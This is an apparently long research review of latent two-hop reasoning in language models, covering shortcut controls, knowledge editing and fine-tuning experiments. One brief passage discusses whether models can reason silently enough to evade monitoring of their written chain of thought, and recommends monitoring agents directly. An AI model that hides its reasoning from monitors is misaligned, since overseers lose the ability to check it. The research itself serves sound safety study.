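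The tests covered nested arithmetic and turning questions about US geography into database queries. The best models, versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, were consistent less than 50% of the time on the arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on the geography.

However, the definition counts a model as consistent only if its answer to the sub-question is correct, so a model that gets the sub-question wrong and then follows that wrong answer to the end is labelled inconsistent. The El Paso case would count as a failure. In arithmetic, about 90% of the inconsistencies were final answers that differed although the sub-answer was right. By the definition, the rest should be cases where the final answer followed a wrong sub-answer. But the measure leaves out wrong sub-answers that the model did not follow, so we can't tell how often models follow their own mistakes.

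Yang and colleagues chose consistency over accuracy with the same problem in mind. Consistency can still detect a second hop when the model is wrong about the bridge entity's mother, which accuracy can't do. However, they didn't report separate results for cases where the model's belief was false.

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, went further by asking questions that have no correct answer. They began with ordinary two-hop questions about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its calling code. In four small open models, they used the logit lens to measure the strength of 117 country names in the middle layers. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted the strength of each possible final answer from those measurements.

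Shalev and colleagues then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to questions about 100 people who do not exist. It explained more than 30% of the variation in the final answers on average, compared with more than 50% for the real celebrities. So even when the model could only guess at a country, its final answer partly correlated with that guess. A stored link can't explain this, because nobody had written about these people. But the study measured only correlation. An invented name that sounds Italian might make both "Italy" and Italy's calling code more likely, without the first leading to the second.

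Their results also complicate the El Paso test. The middle layers often contained several candidate countries at once, ranked by strength in the same order as the corresponding final answers. If a model only slightly favours New Mexico over Texas, both states may influence the second hop, even though its one-hop answer names only New Mexico. The test should therefore work best with false beliefs to which the model assigns high probability.

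### Telling the model to suppose something false

A tester can also supply the false fact in the prompt, but this is a weak test of latent two-hop reasoning. The question "If Dallas were in Oklahoma, what would be the capital of the state containing Dallas?" names the bridge entity, Oklahoma, so the model needs to recall only one fact. A premise about the second fact, such as "If the capital of Texas were Houston", puts the answer in the prompt, where the model could copy it.

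Failures on such questions are no easier to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models a premise and then asked them yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth.

When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90% of questions correctly. When it added something new, their accuracy was 60–75%. When it contradicted what they knew, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

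But GPT-5 was reasoning before it answered, and GPT-4o did poorly even when the researchers asked it for a chain of thought, so a specific weakness in silent reasoning can't explain these results. Perhaps the models rejected the premise. Yamin and colleagues think that later stages of training, which reward agreement with established facts, are probably part of the cause. A model might also reasonably take the cactus question to be about real rain. Both models now have stronger successors, so the scores are dated.

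### Editing the fact

Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, which avoids the problem of a premise the model might reject. The two-hop answer should change with the edited fact, as with the edit that moved Dallas to Oklahoma. If a model is edited to place gelato's origin in Portugal, it should name Lisbon instead of Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes an edit should cause, and found that the main editing methods often failed to produce them. Two-hop questions were the hardest category, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024).

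*MQuAKE* (2023), another widely used test, gave a similar result with an older open model, GPT-J. When facts were updated to reflect real-world changes, most editing methods made the model recall the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below the unedited model's. Letting it write out its reasoning recovered much of the loss. The model evidently had the new facts but often failed to use them without writing them down.

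Ju and colleagues attributed some of these failures to stored links. They used three methods to edit the facts behind 3,000 questions in GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, and asked each question in three wordings. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model got each individual fact right but still gave the old answer to the full question.

Depending on the model and method, the model kept the old answer at least once for 15–24% of the questions, despite getting the single facts right. It gave some other wrong answer, again despite correct single facts, for 39–58%. The old answer persisted more often when the head and answer entities appeared together more often in Wikipedia, as one would expect if the model had memorised the link between them.

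Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the supposed links by switching off the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers. In LLaMA-2, with facts edited by a method called ROME and entities that often appear together, this cut shortcut failures from 32% to 25% but raised successes only from 18% to 19%, so removing a link rarely led to the correct new answer.

### Two explanations for the old answer

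A model that still answers "Rome" after the gelato edit might be combining two facts correctly but starting from the old fact, rather than using a shortcut. Shi's results suggest that this happens often.

Shi separated two kinds of question that *MQuAKE* scores usually combine. In the first, the edited fact is the last step, so the answer is the word the edit trained the model to say. Ordinary fine-tuning on sentences stating the new fact gave the right answer to 81–89% of these questions. In the second, the edited fact supplies the bridge entity, as with gelato and Portugal, so the edit doesn't train the model to say the answer. The same method gave the right answer to only 30% of 213 such questions in each of three small open models. Using their original facts, these models correctly answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions.

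The reason seems to be that fine-tuning mostly taught the models to output "Portugal" in response to the direct question. Within the two-hop question, the hidden state at "the country where gelato originated" changed little. Shi compared this state in Qwen2.5-7B with the states the model produces when given the old or new entity's name. At the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge entity, the state was closer to the one for the new entity in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards.

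Shi then replaced that hidden state with the one for the new entity and left the rest of the edited model unchanged. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55%. When Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%. If the old answers had all come from a direct link between gelato and Rome, correcting the intermediate country should not have helped this much. But nearly half the answers were still wrong, and such shortcuts could explain some of those.

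The editing method also affects the results. AlphaEdit writes a new fact into early layers at the named subject. With this method, the three models answered 30–58% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 6–12% when it was the second hop, whose subject was the unnamed bridge entity. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) studied ROME in GPT-J and attributed part of the failure to edits made in layers too late for the rest of the computation to use. Repeating the same edit at several layers raised two-hop accuracy by at least 15.5 percentage points.

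So an edit may fail to change the answer to a two-hop question only because the new fact isn't stored where the second hop can use it. That failure doesn't show that the model can't combine facts, or that it answered the original question by a shortcut.

Successful edits are more informative, because text from before the edit is unlikely to have linked gelato to Lisbon. Shi removed 31 questions whose answers appeared in the training sentences, and ordinary fine-tuning still succeeded on 20–22% of the rest. Some of these successes may not be purely latent, because the scoring accepted a correct answer anywhere in the first ten tokens, even after the model had named the country. On all 213 questions, a stricter score that ruled this out lowered the success rate for fine-tuning from 30% to between 11% and 21%.

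Shi also developed a training method that makes the hidden state at "the country where gelato originated" resemble the model's state when it reads "Portugal" in a neutral sentence. After this training, which used no two-hop examples, the three models answered 62–71% of the 213 questions correctly, more than with their original facts. On the stricter score, they got 45–53%, compared with 30–37% for the original facts.

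In a final experiment, Shi used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on first-hop facts it already knew. Shi then tested the model on 203 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, with second hops that were not used in training. The model had to answer directly, and naming the bridge entity first counted as an error. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered accuracy to 57%. A compositionality gap may therefore depend partly on how a model has stored its facts, even when it can recall each one on request.

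## How many correct answers come from shortcuts?

Press and colleagues first measured the compositionality gap on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They wrote a set of questions called Compositional Celebrities, which asks, for instance, for the capital of a famous person's home country. Larger models knew more of the single facts, but the gap did not narrow. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) still describes the gap as robust to model scale, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites the result as evidence that making models bigger isn't enough.

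Newer model families do improve somewhat with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in Llama 3, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in OLMo 2. The gains got smaller as the models grew, and the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion version. These figures combine four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two of the tasks resemble the celebrity questions, asking for the capital of the country containing a park and the birth year of a book's author. The other two are arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

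Larger models memorise more links between names, which would narrow the gap even if they combined facts no better than smaller models. For example, one item in the park task leads from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States and then to Washington, D.C. Mount Rainier is in the state of Washington, so a model could produce the first word of the right answer by associating the park with the state. To tell whether larger models also combine facts better, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from a stored link.

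### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a question set for this purpose called SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"). Yang also led the earlier study of LLaMA-2. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, covers 7,232 questions and 41 models.

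Their running example is a prompt that asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents about her mention the United States. A model might therefore output "United States" without working out the year or having any information about the Olympics.

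The researchers first chose relations and facts that make such links unlikely. They also removed partial matches, where the wording gives away some of the answer. An example would be "The capital of the state containing Oklahoma City University", because the university's name contains the answer.

Next they looked for the head and answer entities in 4.8 billion documents from several collections of pretraining text. They dropped a question if both entities appeared in even one document. They searched for every combination of the entities' alternative names, and for some questions they also used Google Search. This filter is strict enough to drop the Johansson question, and it can drop a question just because one long document mentions both entities in unrelated passages.

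The remaining controls depend on the model being tested. To catch guessing, the researchers delete the head entity from the prompt, as Biran and colleagues did. Without Johansson's name, the Olympics prompt gives no information about the year, but "United States" is still a good guess because it has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. If a model still answers correctly, the question doesn't count towards its score. Different models guess differently, so each is scored on a slightly different set of questions.

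Deleted-entity prompts are still in use. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of two-hop questions in several languages, includes the prompt "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?", which omits the name of the former Canadian prime minister Stephen Harper. But these prompts can't detect a model that goes from "Johansson" to "American" to "United States", because that guess depends on the name, so SOCRATES also needs the document search.

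Finally, the researchers exclude any question where the model writes out the bridge entity before answering. A model that continues the Olympics prompt by mentioning 1984 and then names the United States has done some of its reasoning in writing, without being asked to. The model's latent composability is its accuracy given both facts on the remaining questions.

Suppose a model knows both facts for each of 100 questions and answers 26 of the questions correctly. It gives the same answer to 15 of those 26 when the head entity is deleted, and it writes out the bridge entity before answering another 5. Removing these 20 questions leaves 6 correct answers out of 80, which lowers the model's score from 26% to 7.5%.

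### Years and countries

Scores on SOCRATES were low: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, had a latent composability of 8.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could reason in writing. It evidently had the facts in a usable form and could interpret the questions, but could seldom combine the facts without writing.

These averages are misleading because the result depends almost entirely on the type of bridge entity. The counts below are totals across the question types in the paper.

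| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of all questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | about 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| All types | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Questions with a year in the middle make up nearly the whole set, so they determine the average. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they contribute 96.4% × 6.7%, or about 6.5 percentage points, and the country questions contribute 2.3% × 82.6%, or about 1.9 points. Together these come to the 8.4% that the researchers reported. (The calculation is approximate, because each model's score covers only the facts it knows, and about 90 questions have other types of bridge.)

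With equal numbers of year and country questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45% by giving the same answers. Its 8.4% score therefore mostly reflects how rarely it could combine two facts when it had to find a year first, and is weak evidence of how often it could combine two facts in general. *Bridge Routing Heads* has a very different mix, with 18,893 entries in which the bridge is a country, so an average over its questions wouldn't be comparable with an average over SOCRATES, even for the same model.

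The country figures are based on at most 166 questions, so the margin of error is around six percentage points either way. That is too large to say whether GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these questions, but the difference between countries and years is far too big to be chance.

It is less clear why years are so much harder. One possibility is that a year has to be exact. If a model's internal estimate of Johansson's birth year is off by one, it will look up a year with no Summer Olympics. A vague idea of a country is more likely to identify the right one. It may also matter how often training text presents years as the subject of a fact.

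The effect of model size also depends on the type of bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher latent composability, but the gain was much greater for some types than for others. Reporting a single gap for each model, as the GPT-3 study did, would hide this difference. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that, in open models, the bridge entity appeared in the hidden states more often for the kinds of question that models answered well.

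### How much the controls matter

To test the effect of their controls, Yang, Kassner and colleagues also ran models on a version of the data that was prone to shortcuts. Latent composability was about three times as high. If a model scores 8% with the controls and 24% without them, then 16 of every 24 correct answers, or two thirds, are beyond what we would expect from its controlled score. This two-thirds figure is probably the closest thing to a direct estimate of how many correct answers come from shortcuts, but it is an average and can't hold for every type of question.

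The inflation must be much smaller for country questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% of them right with the shortcuts removed, so removing the controls could raise its score to 100% at most, a factor of 1.2. A threefold rise is possible only where the controlled score is low, as it is for year questions. A larger share of country questions in the version without controls would also raise its average, even if no model used shortcuts.

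The researchers also applied their co-occurrence check to Compositional Celebrities and found that 85.3% of its questions were prone to shortcuts, including all 468 that go from a person to a country to its capital. That isn't very surprising, since a long biography of a famous person is likely to mention the capital of their country. The gap Press and colleagues measured therefore came mostly from questions that a model might have answered from a stored link, and the true gap in their models may have been wider.

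The same check would remove the Dallas question, because any large collection of web pages will have news reports, sports results and travel guides that mention both Dallas and Austin. Oakland and Sacramento would fail for the same reason, as would Savannah and Atlanta. If every celebrity was mentioned somewhere alongside their country's capital, a major city is very likely to be mentioned alongside the capital of its own state.

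The Dallas question, by contrast, would probably pass the test for guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the leading answers were Albany and Sacramento. This suggests that Austin is not the model's default guess for "the capital of the state", although suppressing features isn't the same as deleting a word from the prompt.

To pass every control, the question would have to name a place in Texas so obscure that no document mentions it along with Austin. But a model may not know which state such a place is in.

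### Possible shortcuts and actual ones

A co-occurrence search shows that a model could have learned a direct link, but not that it did or that it used the link to answer. This is a serious reason not to read the 85.3% as the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts. For example, Dallas and Austin often appear together, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph contains a direct route between them, but replacing Texas with California inside the model still changed its answer to Sacramento.

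The number of matches can also be misleading. Ju and colleagues counted how often pairs of entities appear together, and their examples range from zero, for the musician Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, to tens of thousands. One of the highest counts is for the question "What is the location of the headquarters of the manufacturer of Fanta?", whose answer is Atlanta. They report that "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appear together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. That seems far too many for a soft drink and a city, and perhaps the search also matched words such as "fantasy" and "fantastic".

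Errors like this do little harm in a filter, because they only remove questions the researchers could have kept. They matter more when someone uses the same kind of count to estimate how common shortcuts are.

Ju and colleagues looked for signs that models use stored links to answer multi-hop questions. They identified the neurons in GPT-J that contributed most to each answer. If the model combines facts, the neurons that matter for the multi-hop question should overlap more with those that matter for the separate facts than if it uses a stored link.

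The overlap was 2.9% when the head and answer entities had appeared together more than ten times, and 3.4% for the other questions. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and both figures are so low that they are hard to interpret. Part of the reason is that the separate facts together activated about ten times as many neurons as the multi-hop question did. When the model reasoned in writing, the overlap was 3.5% for the pairs that often appeared together and 3.6% for the rest. This smaller difference would make sense if writing out the steps makes a model rely less on stored links. The old answers that survived knowledge editing are stronger evidence of stored links, but they could also come from edits that failed to reach the second hop.

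Khandelwal and Pavlick found more direct signs of a route that skips the bridge entity. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they almost never found the director's name in its hidden states with the logit lens. But when it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they nearly always found the opposite in English first. A second method gave similar results.

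A name that the logit lens can't find may still be represented in the model in another form. The prompts in this study also made a direct route more likely than usual, because they contained ten examples of a film followed by a year, with no words such as "director" or "born". Even so, the results suggest that some correct answers come from a direct mapping, and that its use varies a lot between types of question. Use of the direct mapping was only weakly related to accuracy, so a high score on a task doesn't show which route the model took.

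The fame of the entities is another reason to be careful with the threefold figure. Entities that appear together in many documents tend to be well known, and a model is likely to have stored facts about them more firmly, so it may be better at combining those facts as well as more likely to have memorised the answer. Filtering out all such questions could therefore lower the score for either reason. A fairer comparison would match questions with and without co-occurrence by how famous their entities are and how confidently the model recalls each single fact.

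The filter can also let shortcuts through. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so a pair that never appears in 4.8 billion public documents could still appear in theirs. A model could also reach the right answer without using the intended bridge. Ju and colleagues note that it could go through some other entity instead. For instance, a model may associate a small suburb with Dallas and Dallas with Austin, without using the fact that the suburb is in Texas. For country questions, a person's name may suggest a nationality even when the model has never learned where that person was born. Shalev and colleagues' results with invented people suggest that models do respond to such hints.

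### Cases where the training data is known

Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty when they know everything a model has trained on. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its open model OLMo, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points during training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used these to examine individual questions and found cases where OLMo learned to answer a two-hop question correctly even though the head and answer entities had never appeared together in its training text.

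In these cases a memorised link between the two names cannot explain the answer. This is better evidence than a high score from a commercial model, whose training data outsiders can only guess at. But single cases show only that a model can combine facts during pretraining, not how often it does, and the model could still have connected the two names indirectly through another entity.

Researchers who write their own training data can calculate how much a shortcut could contribute to accuracy. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) did this for models trained on an artificial collection of facts. Of the 6,133 two-hop questions held back for testing, 528 had a head entity and answer entity that also appeared together in a single fact. A model that answered all 528 correctly from that direct link and failed every other question would have an accuracy of only 8.6%. The figure was 8.7% for a larger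 set of questions that needed facts from more than one area of expertise. This shortcut therefore can't explain accuracy well above these levels.

The gap between 8.6% and the 85.3% for Compositional Celebrities shows how much the figure depends on the training text. Real documents about famous people contain many links between distant facts, while a list of single facts contains few. The 8.6% is an upper bound and doesn't measure what models did, so the same study also compared models with a simple strategy of always guessing the most common entity of the right type.

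### Results since 2024

The SOCRATES scores are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of stronger models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports much better results from later models on a different set of questions that also limits shortcuts.

For a closer comparison, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of facts about popular entities from Wikidata, a public database. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly when they knew both facts. On chains of four or more facts, they answered no more than 12% correctly.

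Those scores are several times higher than the 2024 averages on SOCRATES, but the two tests differ too much for the comparison to show how far models have improved. One difference is the mix of bridge entities. In the *ImplicitHop* question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", for example, the bridge is a person and the answer is a year.

The control for shortcuts is also weaker. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or if an entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. Wikidata would not normally link *Jaws* directly to 1946, the year of Steven Spielberg's birth, so the question about the film would pass. But almost any biography of Spielberg mentions both, so a document search like the one for SOCRATES would have excluded the question. Some of the 37–64% may therefore come from stored links, but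 measuring how much would require that search.

Detkov and colleagues also ran a version that rules out links stored from training. They gave the facts in the prompt and replaced every entity with an invented name. They mixed in sixteen other chains with the same relations to stop the models from picking out the answer by its type. The three models answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of the three-hop questions.

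So these models can follow two links without writing out the intermediate step when both facts are in the prompt. Much of their difficulty with ordinary two-hop questions must come from having to recall the facts from memory. However, when the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points, the same models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. That task is harder in one respect, because each point can have several neighbours and the model has to avoid naming any of them.

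## Can models combine facts they have just been taught?

A model can memorise a link between two names only if its training text connects them, so researchers can rule out memorised links by inventing the facts. They fine-tune a model (train it further) on statements about fictional people, keeping the two facts behind each question in separate documents so that no document states the answer. If the model then answers correctly without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning more often than chance, it must have combined the facts internally.

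Balesni and colleagues ran tests of this kind and changed their conclusion within a year. In November 2024 they published *The Two-Hop Curse*, their name for a model's complete failure to combine facts it learned separately. They thought the results hinted at a fundamental limit on latent reasoning in current models. In 2025 they added an experiment with a different result and retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revised paper calls language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

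### When both facts are invented

The researchers wrote 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. (The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3.) The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity.

| | 450 demonstrated triplets | 243 held-out triplets |
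|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Training | Training |
| Two-hop questions with CoT | Training | Test |
| Two-hop questions without CoT | Training | Test |

The demonstrated triplets gave the models practice at answering two-hop questions directly, in case they failed only because the task was unfamiliar. With 30 paraphrases of every question and answer, the training set came to 68,580 examples.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could usually answer the held-out questions when they wrote out the steps. Without this chain of thought, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers restricted the output to the list of possible answers, so they could not fail by giving an irrelevant answer.

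Accuracy alone could hide a partial success, because it counts only the model's top answer. The researchers therefore also measured the test loss, which for a one-token answer is

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer)

Suppose there are 240 possible cities and the model considers them all equally likely. The loss is then ln 240, or about 5.5. If the model had learned enough to give the correct answer, "Showing", a probability of 5%, but gave some other city 6%, it would still get the question wrong, but its loss would fall to about 3.0.

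Throughout training, Llama and Qwen had almost the same loss on the correct answers as on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the right city was about as likely as a wrong one. This comparison was not possible for the two GPT models, so some partial learning there might have gone unnoticed.

Removing the CoT examples, or all the two-hop examples, from Llama's training data made the model worse at answering with CoT, but its accuracy without CoT stayed at chance. The two-hop examples evidently hadn't taught it to combine facts without writing out its reasoning.

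One possible reason is that the practice questions were too easy to memorise. Each bridge person appeared in two single facts and one two-hop fact, so a model could do well in training by storing 450 extra answers. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a different ratio of two-hop to single facts might have made the models more likely to learn a general method. They add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has the right ratio.

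### Two attempts to force the combination

If the only problem were that the models stored facts in the wrong order of layers, they should still have answered about half of the 243 held-out questions correctly. Their accuracy was at chance level, which already suggested that something else was wrong.

To test this directly, the researchers controlled where Llama stored the facts. They taught it who was married to whom while updating only layers 0–12, then taught it the birthplaces while updating only layers 12–24. Finally, they trained all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran these three stages twice to limit how much the model forgot between stages. As a control, they ran the same stages while updating all layers in each one.

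Training in stages made the model somewhat worse at recalling single facts and at answering with CoT, though it could still do both. Putting the facts in the right order slightly lowered the loss on two-hop questions, but the loss remained close to chance level.

The other attempt was to train the bridge entity into the model's hidden state. Ordinary training rewards the right final answer however the model finds it, including by memorisation. So the researchers added a second objective at layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity ("Russ's spouse"):

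total loss = language-modelling loss + c × auxiliary loss

One version of the auxiliary loss used the logit lens and penalised the model unless the hidden state predicted the word "Hay". The other penalised the model unless the hidden state resembled its input embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the first layer. Neither version improved accuracy without CoT.

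This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the held-out ones, so the model had memorised the bridge entity for each training question and had not learned to find new ones. Since the right bridge entity was missing from layer 10 on the test questions, the experiment couldn't show what would happen if it were present.

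### When the two facts share a document

The same models did succeed when a single training document stated both facts, one after the other. They also succeeded when the prompt contained both facts.

The shared-document result is doubtful evidence of composition. When a model learns to predict "Showing" in a document that mentioned Russ one sentence earlier, training can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing that skips Hay. Balesni and colleagues gave this explanation in the first version of their paper.

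Other versions of the test inserted text between the two facts. Extra details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference, but a direct link between the facts would survive those too. Adding facts about other couples was a more informative test. With three other couples in the document, Llama's accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. With ten, it fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

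A loose association could also produce this pattern. If a document names four couples and four cities, the model might link Russ to all four cities and pick one, which would make it right far more often than picking from every city in the dataset. A better test would include only answers that name a city from the right document. Among those, a model relying only on association should be right about a quarter of the time, and a model that combines the facts should do better. Balesni and colleagues did not make this comparison.

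Success is less ambiguous when both facts are in the prompt. The word "Hay" is then part of the input, so the model can find it with attention instead of recalling it from memory. Like success on the invented chains that Detkov and colleagues put in their prompts, this shows that a model can follow two links, but not whether it can do so with facts stored in its weights.

### When only one fact is invented

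The experiment that changed the paper's conclusion combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model already knows who created Python, but no pretraining text could have linked that person to this Kevin.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used a similar semi-synthetic design with one type of entity, linking people to cities. Balesni and colleagues extended it to 17 datasets with different types of bridge entity and 63 question forms. The models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without CoT.

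If a model combined the facts perfectly whenever it knew both, and its knowledge of one was independent of its knowledge of the other, its expected accuracy would be

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

So 20% is a little under a third of what perfect combination would give. The results also varied a lot with the types of bridge entity and answer, as they did for years and countries in SOCRATES.

Some of the 20% must be lucky guesses. Asked which city a certain bridge is in, a model can do fairly well by naming a city with famous bridges. Shi measured this guessing by running a version of the same benchmark, with 18 sets of 20 facts and 1,380 two-hop questions, on two models before and after training.

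| Two-hop accuracy without CoT | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the invented facts | 8% | 9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the better of the two auxiliary objectives | 22% | 20% |
| With Shi's training method | 49% | 41% |
| With the real entity named in the question | 67% | 66% |

For Llama, ordinary fine-tuning roughly reproduced the original result, and a rise from 8% to 17% over this many questions is too large to be noise. But guessing alone would have produced about half of the model's correct answers after training. For Qwen, the rise was only two percentage points, which could be noise.

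Fine-tuning might also improve the model's guesses. A model fine-tuned on facts about 20 particular bridges may favour the cities those bridges are in, even if it hasn't learned which person works at which bridge. Balesni and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled answers from the same dataset. A general preference for those cities would lower both losses equally.

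### How the conclusion changed

In the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues also tested commercial and open models on real facts. Without CoT, the models got no questions right in more than half the categories, which seemed to support the idea of a general limit. They compared the curse with the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

The semi-synthetic result rules out a general inability to combine facts without CoT. Success on even one kind of question that requires combining facts shows that latent two-hop reasoning is possible, however often the model fails on other kinds. The 2025 version therefore claims complete failure only for cases where the model learned both facts separately in fine-tuning.

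Balesni and colleagues now warn against two opposite errors. A spurious success is a correct answer that a tester attributes to reasoning but that came from memory or a shortcut. A spurious failure is a poor result caused by an artificial experiment rather than a real limit of the model. Their experiment with two invented facts may have produced a spurious failure, since commercial models do not normally learn about the world from a few dozen paraphrases of isolated statements.

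They also no longer think two-hop questions are a good way to decide whether developers can rely on reading a model's chain of thought. They recommend testing this directly, by giving agents realistic tasks while another model monitors the agents' written reasoning.

### Why a new fact can be known but unusable

Balesni and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns the bridge entity separately as an output and as an input, and its internal states for the two need not match. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" when it reads the name. To answer the two-hop question without writing "Hay" down, the model has to use the internal state that leads to the output "Hay" as though it had just read the name. Writing the name down solves the problem because the output then becomes an input.

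This could also explain why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help. The layers that learned the marriages only had to produce a state that the later layers would turn into the word "Hay". The layers that learned the birthplaces were trained on states that came from reading "Hay" in the text, and nothing in the training made the two kinds of state alike.

Python is different because it appeared many times in pretraining, both as an answer and as a subject. A model that learns to output "Python" for Kevin may partly activate a representation that it can already use to retrieve other facts about Python. This would account for some success, though Balesni and colleagues cannot fully explain why real bridge entities work better.

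Shi tested the explanation more closely with the edited facts described earlier, such as gelato's new origin in Portugal. During fine-tuning, Shi used short phrases that describe the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. Shi trained the hidden state at the end of each phrase to resemble one of several targets, keeping everything else the same. Most test questions used other wordings, such as "the country where gelato originated". The table shows how often the three models then answered two-hop questions correctly.

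| Target for the hidden state | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% |
| The state after the model reads "Portugal" | 62–71% |
| The direction that makes the model output "Portugal" | 22–23% |
| The input embedding of "Portugal" | 25–27% |
| The state after reading an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

The result supports the idea of a mismatch but changes the details. The second hop needs the state that the model builds up over several layers after reading the bridge entity's name. As Balesni and colleagues suspected, it can't use the output form of the entity, but it can't use the raw input form either. The two auxiliary objectives in the original experiments targeted those two forms, so they might have failed even if the model had learned to apply them to new questions.

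Many of the wrong answers also fit this account, in which the model has learned to output a particular word. In 25–56% of their errors on the edited facts, models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or by a related editing method gave the bridge entity, answering "Latvia" when asked for an official language.

The layer at which the model has the intermediate answer also matters. Shi taught a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a made-up relation, "holiday destination", and then inserted the model's own representation of the destination at different layers. Inserting it in layers 8–16 raised accuracy on the second hop from 10% to 80%, but from layer 24 onwards accuracy reached at most 17%. So the model could complete the second hop when the destination was supplied early enough and in the right form.

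Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, made a similar repair to the architecture. They built looped transformers that run the input through the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, much like writing the word down without showing it. When trained only on answers, two of the three variants answered almost all of a set of held-out two-hop questions correctly. When the models were trained on every token, as ordinary language models are, accuracy rose and then declined.

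Another possible explanation is that a transformer has to learn a fact twice, once as the first step of a chain and once as the second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) found evidence for this in small models trained from scratch. These models could combine two facts only if each had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. The held-out facts about Russ and Hay had never appeared in any two-hop question, so this rule correctly predicts the failure.

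The rule fits the semi-synthetic result less well. The fact about Kevin's favourite language had never been part of a two-hop question either, yet Llama sometimes used it correctly. Perhaps a large pretrained model needs the extra exposure only for the second fact, and it could have had that exposure for facts about Python. Or perhaps the rule describes small models better than large ones.

### Attempts to lift the curse

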